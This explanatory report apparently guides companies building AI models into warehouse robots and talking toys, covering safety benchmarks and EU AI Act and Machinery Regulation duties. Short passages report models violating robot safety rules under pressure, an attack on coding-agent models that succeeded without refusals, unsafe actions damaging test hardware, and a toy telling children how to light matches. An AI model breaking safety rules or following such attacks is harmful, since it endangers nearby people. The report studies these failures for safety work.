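A 93.0% score for noticing people means seven errors in every hundred test items. At that rate, a warehouse robot that 50 people walked past in a shift would misjudge three or four of them. The score doesn't show whether the model would miss those people or stop for no reason. Engineers who use ISO 13849-1, a standard that Jindal and colleagues hope AI systems will eventually meet, rate safety controls by dangerous failures per hour, and the level that industrial robots commonly need allows fewer than one per million hours. A percentage of correct answers about pictures can't be converted into an hourly failure rate. Google DeepMind seems to agree, since its safety page for the 1.5 models describes stopping for people as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

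The tests also leave out the rest of the robot. *ARC* lists sensor errors, imprecise motors and shifts lasting many hours among the things ASIMOV doesn't capture. The list is sound, though *ARC*'s publisher, Wybe Labs, promotes its own certification scheme to fill the gap. Dropping scenarios on which people disagree also makes the text test cleaner and easier. For example, five raters may disagree about whether a crate sits too close to the edge.

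A robot can also succeed at a task in an unsafe way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents in the physical world, describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robots against safety rules throughout a task. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time at tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. The crate accident could easily have counted as a success, since the robot cleared the aisle and the crate was on the shelf.

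Other public tests won't help a warehouse much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots and other embodied agents mostly take place in simulated households.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards have mostly dealt with other risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, had no safety tests on physical devices. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, included a simulated four-legged robot, but only as a machine-learning research exercise in which the model had to train the robot's controller. An integrator should search the card for the exact model it plans to use and check whether any robot test measures safety or only skill.

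Other organizations have tested both companies' models on physical safety. The first two rows below are from Google's July 2026 comparison, as copied by Utomo. The others are from *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026), which used older and smaller models.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT 5.6 Sol | Safety instructions; people within 1 m | 91.4%; 83.4% |
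| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Same | 95.9%; 77.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | Directing a humanoid, text only | 3.8 violations per session on average |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same | At or near zero violations |

Bajrami and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA gave each model five rules based on a robot safety standard. For example, the robot had to slow to 30% of its top speed when a person was within a meter and stop when the person was within half a meter. Each session had 100 commands with made-up sensor readings, and some of the commands pressed the model to ignore a rule. The researchers also counted excessive caution as a fault, because a robot that refuses to move when it is allowed to move slowly isn't much use.

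The study also found that the integrator's software can change the result. Sending the model a shortened history of the session cut total faults by 42% to 57% for every cloud model. But for GPT-4o-mini it nearly doubled outright violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A provider can't put that violation rate in a system card, because it depends on how the integrator writes its software.

Neither comparison put a real robot near people, and the Fraunhofer trials on a physical humanoid were still under way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions an evaluation in which a leading model controlled a robot's hand or tool directly, and the testers stopped the real-robot trials after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. The overview also describes an attack on GPT-6-series models running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Human annotators judged the attack successful in 72% to 94% of cases, and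 the models never refused.

### The legal minimum in the EU

In the EU, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and to keep that information up to date. The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

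Annex XII contains the minimum list:

- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of systems it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods and license
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, where that applies
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions for use
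- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

An integrator could receive all of this and still not know how often the planner leaves a crate hanging over an edge. The list doesn't include error rates, response times or advance notice of changes. The Act does require providers to document test results, but under Article 53(1)(a), which covers what they must give regulators on request. The integrator's best argument for getting this information is therefore the provider's general duty to explain the model's limitations. A provider that has measured collision rates would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant to those limitations. But Article 53 doesn't oblige it to run new tests on the integrator's robot.

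Two gaps in this duty particularly affect robots. First, providers that release a model under a free and open-source license, with public weights, are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator that downloads the weights may therefore have no right to request the information. Second, Article 53 may not cover models that output only robot actions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if its training used a large amount of computing power and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ER 2 outputs text, so it probably qualifies. On-Device 2, the model that moves the arm, outputs only robot actions and may not qualify.

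The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out steps for complying with Article 53. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its model documentation form marks which items go to integrators and which go only to regulators. Google's ER 2 card seems to follow this form, with entries on model dependencies, distribution, and required hardware and software. That may be why the card has so little on how robots fail.

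The code's most useful promise is that signatories will, when asked, give integrators the further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own systems. Signatories must publish contact details for integrators and answer requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain this promise. Even an answer that met this deadline could have taken up half of the month that integrators had to switch from ER 1.6 to ER 2.

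Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under it since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. ER 2 came out on July 30, 2026, three days before the Commission could impose fines, so it does not get this extra time.

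No fine or formal order over missing information for integrators appears to be public as of early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months, and the Commission may be making inquiries in private. An integrator that gets no answer can file a complaint under Article 89. The complaint must set out the facts and the rule the provider allegedly broke, which is much easier with a dated written request. Integrators of high-risk AI systems may also have a claim to cooperation under Article 25.

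### What to ask and what to test

The integrator should send its questions before it commits to a model, when the provider still has a sale to lose.

| Question for the provider | Test to run if no answer comes |
|---|---|
| Which mistakes does the model make most often when it directs robots? | Place loads of every size near edges, people and obstacles, and record every unsafe result |
| On which robots, and over how many attempts, did you measure success and collisions? | Run the device's real tasks on the finished device, counting unsafe successes as failures |
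| What does the model do with vague instructions, or ones that conflict with a safety rule? | Give such instructions early and late in long sessions, using the program that will ship |
| How slow are the slowest 1% of responses? | Log response times at a working site for several weeks, and cut the connection in the middle of a lift |
| How much notice do you give before changing or retiring a version? Can a model change under the same name? | Send the same test scenes every day, look for changes in the answers, and repeat all tests before any switch |
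| Will you tell us about dangerous faults that other customers report? | None; follow release notes and public incident reports |

Testing cannot replace the provider's answer to the last question, because only the provider hears from all of its customers. In the United States, information the provider withheld could matter in a failure-to-warn claim.

The integrator also has to decide how much testing is enough. If a robot puts down a crate badly with probability *p*, the chance that it makes *n* good placements in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule that after *n* placements without a failure, the integrator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Three hundred good placements in a row therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At 480 placements per shift, that could still mean almost five badly placed crates.

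To show that fewer than one placement in 10,000 fails, the integrator would need about 30,000 placements without a failure. That would take one robot more than 60 shifts, or ten robots a little over six. The placements also have to vary as much as they will in use, since repeating an easy placement 30,000 times proves very little.

The same arithmetic can be used to check other people's thresholds. For a robot in a care home, *ARC* proposes at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours. But even a robot that needed none in 400 hours could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the proposed limit. Confirming the limit would take at least 1,200 hours without an intervention. Wybe Labs describes its numbers as proposals, not validated values, and an integrator that adopted them unchanged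 would stop testing too early.

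## Settling who is the provider under the EU AI Act

How much help an integrator can demand in the EU also depends on its legal role. The AI Act places most of its product-safety duties on the "provider" of an AI system, who may not be the company that trained the model. In a talking bear, for example, the AI system is the model plus the instructions, filters and software that turn a child's question into a spoken answer. The system's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For most devices, that company is the integrator. Calling it the *legal provider* avoids confusion with the model provider.

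Being the legal provider is demanding only if the system is high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For an ordinary talking device, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI. The integrator therefore has to classify the device before it can work out which duties each party has, and to whom.

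### The high-risk test for products

The EU changed the test in the summer of 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's alert. An integrator now has to work through three questions:

1. Does a law in Section A of the Act's Annex I cover the product? Section A includes the EU laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices.
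2. Is the AI system a safety component of that product, or is it itself the regulated product?
3. Does that law require an outside body to assess the product, for reasons of health or safety?

The system is high-risk if all three answers are yes. The crate robot fails this test at the first question because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where the AI requirements have to come from the product's own law.

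A device can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recognizing emotions from biometric data such as a voice. A toy bear that guesses from a child's voice whether the child is sad could be high-risk even if it did not qualify under the product test.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfills a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Omnibus now defines fulfilling a safety function as having the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of persons or property.

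The legal provider has a lot of control over the intended purpose, since it writes the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, but much less over the consequences of a failure. If an integrator calls its system a convenience feature, a failure will still have the same consequences.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimization, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
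- **Article 6(1b)** brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the outside assessment. If a product needs one solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, the assessment doesn't count.

Article 6(1b) removes most of the exemption in Article 6(1a). But it doesn't mention property, so a convenience system that could ruin a carpet but not hurt anyone might now avoid high-risk classification, even though the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) still covers property. The Omnibus doesn't explain how Articles 6(1b) and 3(14) fit together.

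Article 6(1c) matters for almost every device that uses a cloud model. A toy with a Wi-Fi chip is also radio equipment, and EU radio law sometimes requires an outside assessment. Without this new paragraph, a toymaker might have had to argue about whether the Wi-Fi chip made the toy high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) predate the final text of the Omnibus but interpret the consequences of failure in much the same way. One example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that only schedules the heating around the family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of its failure is a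 cold house or a large bill. The Commission's only toy example, a system that recommends music, is not a safety component either.

### Working the test on a talking bear

A bear that holds open-ended conversations with a six-year-old is much harder to classify than one that recommends music. It is clearly a toy, so a Section A law covers it, but it is unclear whether its AI counts as a safety component.

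The bear's conversation isn't a safety function, because its purpose is to entertain or teach. But a filter that keeps the bear off dangerous topics may well be one, because its purpose is to prevent harm. FoloToy added a cloud-based filter of this kind after the Kumma scandal. The argument is stronger if the toymaker advertises the filter as protection for children, because advertising helps determine the intended purpose. The wording therefore allows a bear to become high-risk because its maker added a filter, though that would be an odd result.

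The consequences of failure matter more. Kumma told testers how to light a match. A toymaker could reply that the model didn't malfunction, since the explanation may have been accurate, and that no one is harmed unless a child finds matches and follows the instructions. The Commission's draft partly supports this defense, because it requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility. But the draft also counts incorrect outputs as failures, and instructions for lighting a match are surely an incorrect output for a bear made for small children, even if they would be correct for an adult. The danger is hardly theoretical either, since consumer testers have now found toys giving such answers two years in a row.

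It is less certain that psychological harm would count. The draft includes mental health, but its example is psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities. One conversation about sexual fetishes might not cause harm that severe, but a toy that encourages a lonely child for months to confide only in it might. Proving that the toy caused the harm would be difficult.

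The toymaker also has to consider whether the bear as a whole is an AI system that is itself a toy. If so, it wouldn't matter whether any part is a safety component. The draft applies this category to systems that are sold independently, have their own purpose and are regulated directly by a product law. Toy law regulates the bear and not chat software as such, so it seems more natural to treat the software as a component. However, the draft does mention AI systems that are themselves toys, though it gives no example.

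The outside assessment raises a different problem. Under EU toy law, a manufacturer may assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal) that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. A toymaker that follows the standards could argue that its bear can't be high-risk because the law doesn't require an outside assessment.

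The Commission rejects this argument in its draft, relying on a recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the new Toy Safety Regulation, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) describes this reading as broad and warns that it captures more products than businesses may have assumed. The ordinary meaning of "required" supports the toymaker, but the Omnibus supports the Commission. The amended Article 43(3) lets makers of high-risk products keep the option of assessing themselves, which would make no sense if having that option meant the product wasn't high-risk.

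Keeping the option may not help much, because to use it the manufacturer must also apply standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI by then. That standard covers quality management, which is not one of those technical requirements. If the others aren't published in time, the maker of a high-risk bear will need an outside body after all.

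| Device | Section A law? | Safety component? | Outside assessment? | High-risk duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear that only recommends music | Yes, toys | No | Doesn't matter | No |
| Bear that talks freely with small children | Yes, toys | Probably | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Probably |
| Gas boiler with AI-controlled combustion | Yes, gas appliances | Yes, if failure could cause fire or carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes |
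| Crate robot | No, machinery is in Section B | Left to the machinery rules | Left to the machinery rules | Only through the machinery rules |

A toymaker that decides its talking bear is not high-risk should write down its reasons. The guidelines on high-risk classification won't be binding, but the compliance company Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from them (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026), so a company that disagrees with them will need to explain why in writing.

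### When the integrator becomes the legal provider

Article 25 determines which company is the legal provider of a high-risk AI system. For devices, the main rule is Article 25(3). If the system is a safety component of a Section A product, the product's manufacturer is the legal provider when the system is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name, even if the manufacturer didn't train the model. The same applies if the manufacturer adds the system later under its own name, for example through an update that gives speech to toy bears it has already sold.

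Article 25(1) covers companies that take over the role from somebody else. It applies in three situations:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A supermarket that sells a factory's talking bear as its own brand would be an example. The companies may allocate the duties differently by contract.
- A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.
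- A company changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. If a clinic turned a simple talking bear into a monitor that warns of asthma attacks, the bear would probably become a medical device and the clinic its legal provider.

The rule on modifications fits cloud models badly. When a model provider updates a model under the same name, it changes every toy that uses the model. Read literally, Article 25(1) could then make the model provider the legal provider of all those toys. A regulator would probably be reluctant to apply it that way. The toymaker can reduce the problem by describing expected model updates in its original assessment, but only if it knows what the model provider is planning.

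### What the original provider must hand over

When a company takes over a system under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the legal provider of that specific system. In exchange, the amended Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with its successor. Where relevant, it has to:

- supply technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new legal provider meets its duties
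- tell the new legal provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is much closer to what an integrator needs than the minimum list under Article 53. However, the duty covers only *known* failure modes, so a company that never tested its system with small children may have little to report. Article 25's protection of trade secrets also limits the duty.

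The original provider can also avoid the duty under Article 25(2) entirely by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough to meet this condition.

The three big model providers' terms would probably have different effects here. Google's bans on services for children and on safety-critical work don't use the words "high-risk AI system", but the first leaves little doubt that a talking bear is forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic allow toys under conditions, so they would find it harder to claim they had ruled out a high-risk toy. The provider that forbids the most therefore owes the least help, which is a poor incentive. A provider that permits a risky use under sensible conditions may have to open its files, but its lawyers could remove that duty by adding a ban that nobody intends to enforce.

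The European Commission's draft guidelines may make such bans less effective. The Commission considers that a provider can't show its own system isn't intended for high-risk uses just by excluding them in the terms, if its examples or marketing promote those uses. Google's demonstration of ER 2 halting a humanoid is a good test case, because the Commission's first example of a safety component is a vision system that detects people near a robot and triggers a safe stop. The draft doesn't extend this reasoning to the exemption in Article 25(2), but an authority could easily do so.

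Article 25(2) applies to the provider of an earlier AI *system*, but many integrators buy access to a *model*. A toymaker that adapts a finished voice assistant is clearly changing a system. If it sends requests to a model through an API and builds everything else itself, there may be no earlier system to change. A hosted model with its own filters and built-in tools is somewhere in between. The more of the system the toymaker builds, the weaker its claim under Article 25(2), and the more it has to rely on Article 25(4).

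### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the legal provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the paragraph's list of what a supplier may provide, so a model provider can no longer argue that it covers only systems, tools and components.

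Article 25(4) is probably the most valuable part of Article 25 for a toymaker, because it obliges the model provider to agree in writing on the help it will give. The Act requires the training data of a high-risk system to meet quality criteria, and a toymaker that rents a model cannot check data it has never seen. It therefore needs the model provider's help to meet its own duties.

Ordinary API terms are a written agreement, but they mostly list what the customer may not do. Terms that offer no test results, technical access or help with a conformity assessment probably aren't enough. Stating that the model must not be used in high-risk systems doesn't release the supplier either, because that exemption appears only in Article 25(2). A model provider whose terms forbid toys could still argue that it never agreed to supply a toymaker. The toymaker would then be in breach of contract and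 unable to complete its compliance file, so it would need a different model.

Free and open-source suppliers are exempt from the written agreement requirement unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A company that publishes the weights of such a model may therefore be exempt from Article 53's documentation duty but still need a written agreement with each integrator that builds the model into a high-risk product.

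This seems hard to do in practice, because the publisher often doesn't know who has downloaded its model, and a standard license usually offers the software as it is, with no promise of assistance. Perhaps a publisher could attach standard technical commitments to the license. A small toymaker that gets no reply from the publisher should probably assume it can't use the model in a high-risk toy. If a model that outputs only robot actions doesn't count as general-purpose, an open-source release of it could fall within the exemption.

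The situations look like this for a toy that is high-risk:

| Situation | Legal provider | What the other company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker builds its own system on a model from an API | Toymaker | Model provider: a written agreement on assistance |
| Toymaker adapts a finished general voice assistant | Toymaker | Assistant's provider: documentation, failure modes and access, unless it ruled out high-risk uses; also a written agreement |
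| Supermarket sells a finished talking bear under its own name | Supermarket, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | Original toymaker: documentation, failure modes and access |
| Toymaker runs an open-source general-purpose model on the toy | Toymaker | Publisher of the model: a written agreement on assistance |

None of this helps the integrator of the crate robot, because only a short list of the Act's articles applies to products in Section B, and Article 25 is not on it. Nor is Article 25 among the AI Act requirements that the Commission has to carry over into the machinery rules. The integrator can still ask for documentation under Article 53, because the duty to provide it attaches to the model. But the maker of a talking bear may have a stronger legal claim to information about the model's failure modes than the maker of a robot that lifts crates over people's heads.

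### Fines for not cooperating

The Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to fines. As with Article 53, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

A model provider with a turnover of 10 billion euros would face a maximum fine of 300 million euros, while a toymaker with a turnover of 4 million would face a maximum of 120,000. This gives the toymaker some leverage it lacked before, because it can tell the model provider that refusing to sign anything is now a risk for both of them and that the model provider's fine could be far larger.

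National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties for toys and other Annex I products, while the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A toymaker that can't get information may therefore have to complain to its national authority about the missing agreement and to the Commission about missing documentation required by Article 53.

### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

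An integrator that fine-tunes a model could also become the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the Act, with its own duties under Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding but as the basis for enforcement.

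Integrators often don't know how much computing power it took to train the original model. In that case, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ calculations if the original is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models.

Fine-tuning for a device rarely comes anywhere near this. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

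*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or small pieces of data, that the model processes in training. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 one-minute demonstrations. If each demonstration has ten steps per second and each step takes 1,000 tokens, the data set has 120 million tokens. Going through it ten times makes 1.2 billion. The total is about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly 1,500 times below the lower threshold.

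An integrator that crossed the threshold would have to document its own modification, including the new training data, but not the whole model.

The compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of safety risk. Fine-tuning a toy bear's model on a few hundred badly chosen conversations could make it more willing to discuss matches while using almost no computing power. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risks. This test would catch the change to the bear's model, but companies would find its result harder to predict, and two reasonable engineers could disagree about it. Missing such changes matters less for a high-risk toy, whose maker is already responsible for the whole system, than for a device that is not high-risk, because there may be nobody with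 a duty under the Act to check what the fine-tuning did.

Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the unmodified model. If a toy gives a dangerous answer, the companies can ask the original model the same question to see whether the fault existed before fine-tuning. This is good advice for downloaded weights, but only the model provider can keep the original version of a cloud model available, and it may have retired that version by the time anyone needs to test it.

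### Dates and guidance

The high-risk rules for products, including Article 25, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than under the original Act. For the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as emotion recognition, they apply from December 2, 2027. The EU postponed both dates largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A toymaker could therefore launch a bear in July 2028 and keep selling identical bears for years.

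This favors devices with the model on board, whose makers can leave the design alone. A bear that relies on a cloud model will need a new model when the model provider retires the old one, which can happen within months. If replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, the exemption ends on the day of the replacement. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether it counts. A toymaker could argue that a newer version of the same model is ordinary maintenance, but that argument looks weak because a new model can change nearly everything the bear says.

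Guidance is late as well. The consultation on the draft classification guidelines closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, no adopted version appears to be public. The Commission also promised to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from the think tank CERRE, described those guidelines, and others on substantial modification, as still in development. They are the documents most likely to settle whether a model behind an API is a system and whether replacing it is a substantial modification.

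The rules could still change before they apply. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may then limit some of the Act's duties for those products, including the duties in Article 25. A toymaker negotiating with a model provider now should therefore put terms on documentation, failure modes and testing access into the contract, so that they remain binding whatever the Commission decides.

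## Meeting the EU Machinery Regulation for robots and other machines

Robots and other machines have their own EU safety law, and since July 2026 the EU has relied on it to deal with the AI inside them as well. From January 20, 2027, that law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Robots that a company first supplied in the EU before that date, in line with the directive, may stay on sale. The exemption covers individual robots, so one built to a 2026 design but first supplied in February 2027 has to meet the new rules.

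The Regulation puts most of its duties on the manufacturer, meaning the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. For the crate robot, this is the integrator. A warehouse business that built a robot for its own use would be a manufacturer too. A manufacturer that ships the robot without its software still has these duties, because the definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for its planned application.

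The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU low-voltage or radio equipment law covers them. This exclusion probably applies to robot vacuum cleaners and perhaps to some larger home robots.

### From risk assessment to CE marking

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment:

1. Define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
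2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from how severe the injury could be and how likely it is.
4. Decide which risks need to be lower.
5. Remove the hazards or reduce the risks, and go through the steps again as the design changes.

In step 5, the Regulation puts safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings to users. The integrator of the crate robot could first have the robot put heavy crates only on the lowest shelf. If customers need the upper shelves, the integrator could add a depth camera that measures any overhang before the gripper opens. It may rely on a sign telling visitors to keep out of the aisle only for the risk that remains after these measures. Step 3 is the hardest for a company that rents its planner, because the company can't estimate how likely a bad placement is without error rates from the provider or from its own tests.

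The machine must also meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation. Several are awkward for a robot that plans through a cloud API:

| Requirement | What it means for the crate robot |
|---|---|
| Losing the network connection must not create a hazardous situation or make the machine drop what it holds | The robot has to hold or set down its crate without help from the model |
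| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Something has to catch a bad position before the arm acts on it |
| An autonomous mobile machine must work in a closed-off zone, detect people and obstacles, or both | The robot needs fences or sensors that work whatever the planner does |
| Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to monitor an autonomous mobile machine remotely, and it must not run without this function | The operator needs trained people and a working link |
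| The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and record changes to it | A cloud model isn't installed on the robot, so a change to it may leave no record there |

No AI planner can be guaranteed to meet the requirement on control logic if it is read literally. The Regulation recognises that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, and in that case it requires the machine to come as close as possible. An integrator could use this provision to excuse the planner's occasional mistakes, but would have difficulty using it to excuse leaving out an overhang check that it could have bought.

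Under the regulation's rule on supervision, a remote supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. A supervisor who sees an overhanging crate on camera can therefore stop the robot, but can't use the supervisory function to make it push the crate back.

The manufacturer records all this in a technical file, which it keeps for at least ten years. The file contains the risk assessment, drawings, test results and the standards the manufacturer applied. If sensor data controls the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the developers tested it. Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. An integrator that rents a cloud model has neither the code nor the training data,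 so the file will be much easier to complete if the model performs no safety function.

Finally, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The declaration makes it responsible for the whole machine's compliance, including parts it didn't build.

### Software as a safety component

The Machinery Regulation expressly includes software in its definition of a safety component, but that definition is narrower than the AI Act's. The component must be designed or intended to perform a safety function, its supplier must sell it separately, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

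The crate planner doesn't meet this definition because it has no safety function and the robot can't do its job without it. It could still be a safety component under the AI Act, simply because its failure endangers people.

A company that sells a safety component is its manufacturer and needs its own risk assessment, technical file, declaration and CE marking. This is the most direct way for a model provider to come under the Machinery Regulation. A provider that sold robot makers a downloadable model for detecting people and stopping the machine would probably need all four. Google's ban on using ER 2 for safety-critical work helps it avoid becoming the manufacturer of a safety component. It is less clear whether a model offered through an API could be covered, since the Regulation applies to the supply of products and doesn't mention answering requests from a server.

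### When machine learning needs an outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists the products that must always be assessed by a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has approved to do these assessments. Two of the entries concern AI and cover separately sold safety components and systems embedded in a machine, if these have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

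The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the complete machine. A robot with a self-learning emergency brake would therefore need an outside check of the brake but not of the planner that decides where crates go.

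The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which causes most of the uncertainty for robot makers. Nearly all models on the market learned only during training, and their weights stay fixed while the robot works unless somebody installs a new version.

On the narrow reading, such a model isn't self-evolving. The word's ordinary meaning supports this reading, as does the Regulation's concern with what a machine might change during its "learning phase". A new version from the provider doesn't make the model self-evolving either, because the change comes from outside.

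The testing company Intertek (2025) favors a broader reading. It agrees that most deployed models are static but argues that the Regulation classifies systems by what they are capable of, not solely by when they learn. A sensible reason for wanting this result is that uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks is one ground for putting a product in Part A, and a large neural network is hard to assess whether or not its weights change.

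The narrow reading fits the text better, but a system's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. For example, a planner that keeps notes on earlier jobs and consults them later may act differently after a month in the warehouse. An integrator that adds such a memory to a safety function should expect a notified body to call the function partially self-evolving.

| Part of the robot | Outside assessment? |
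|---|---|
| Planner with fixed weights that chooses crate positions | No |
| Planner that learns from earlier jobs, with no safety function | No, but extra requirements for self-evolving control systems apply |
| Built-in vision model with fixed weights that stops the robot for people | No on the narrow reading; yes on the broad one |
| Same vision model sold separately as a protective device | Yes, unless it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
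| Vision model that stops the robot for people and keeps learning in use | Yes |

The third row should worry regulators most. On the narrow reading, an integrator could build a neural network into a robot to keep it from hitting people, then self-certify the robot. The robot would still have to meet every essential requirement, but no independent body would check the evidence before sale.

Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by the compliance company IBF Solutions, reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on November 5, 2026, including one on protection against corruption and the safety of control systems. In October, the editors hadn't fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions and were still working on guidance for autonomous mobile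 machines. The official guide won't be binding, but inspectors and notified bodies will probably use it.

Standards are also late. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record that the Commission had asked for standards on AI-powered safety features, with priority work due in January 2026. In April 2025, the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. That may have been a fair reason to wait in 2025, but it is a weaker one now that providers demonstrate models stopping humanoid robots.

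A company that does need a notified body also has to plan for model changes. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, and any change that may affect compliance needs additional approval. A month's notice, as Google gave for ER 2, would leave very little time to test a new version and get it approved.

### Partly completed machinery

Machine builders have long bought unfinished machines from one another, and the Regulation has a category for these called partly completed machinery. It covers assemblies that can't perform a specific application by themselves and are intended only for building into other machinery or equipment. A robot arm without a gripper or a task is a typical example.

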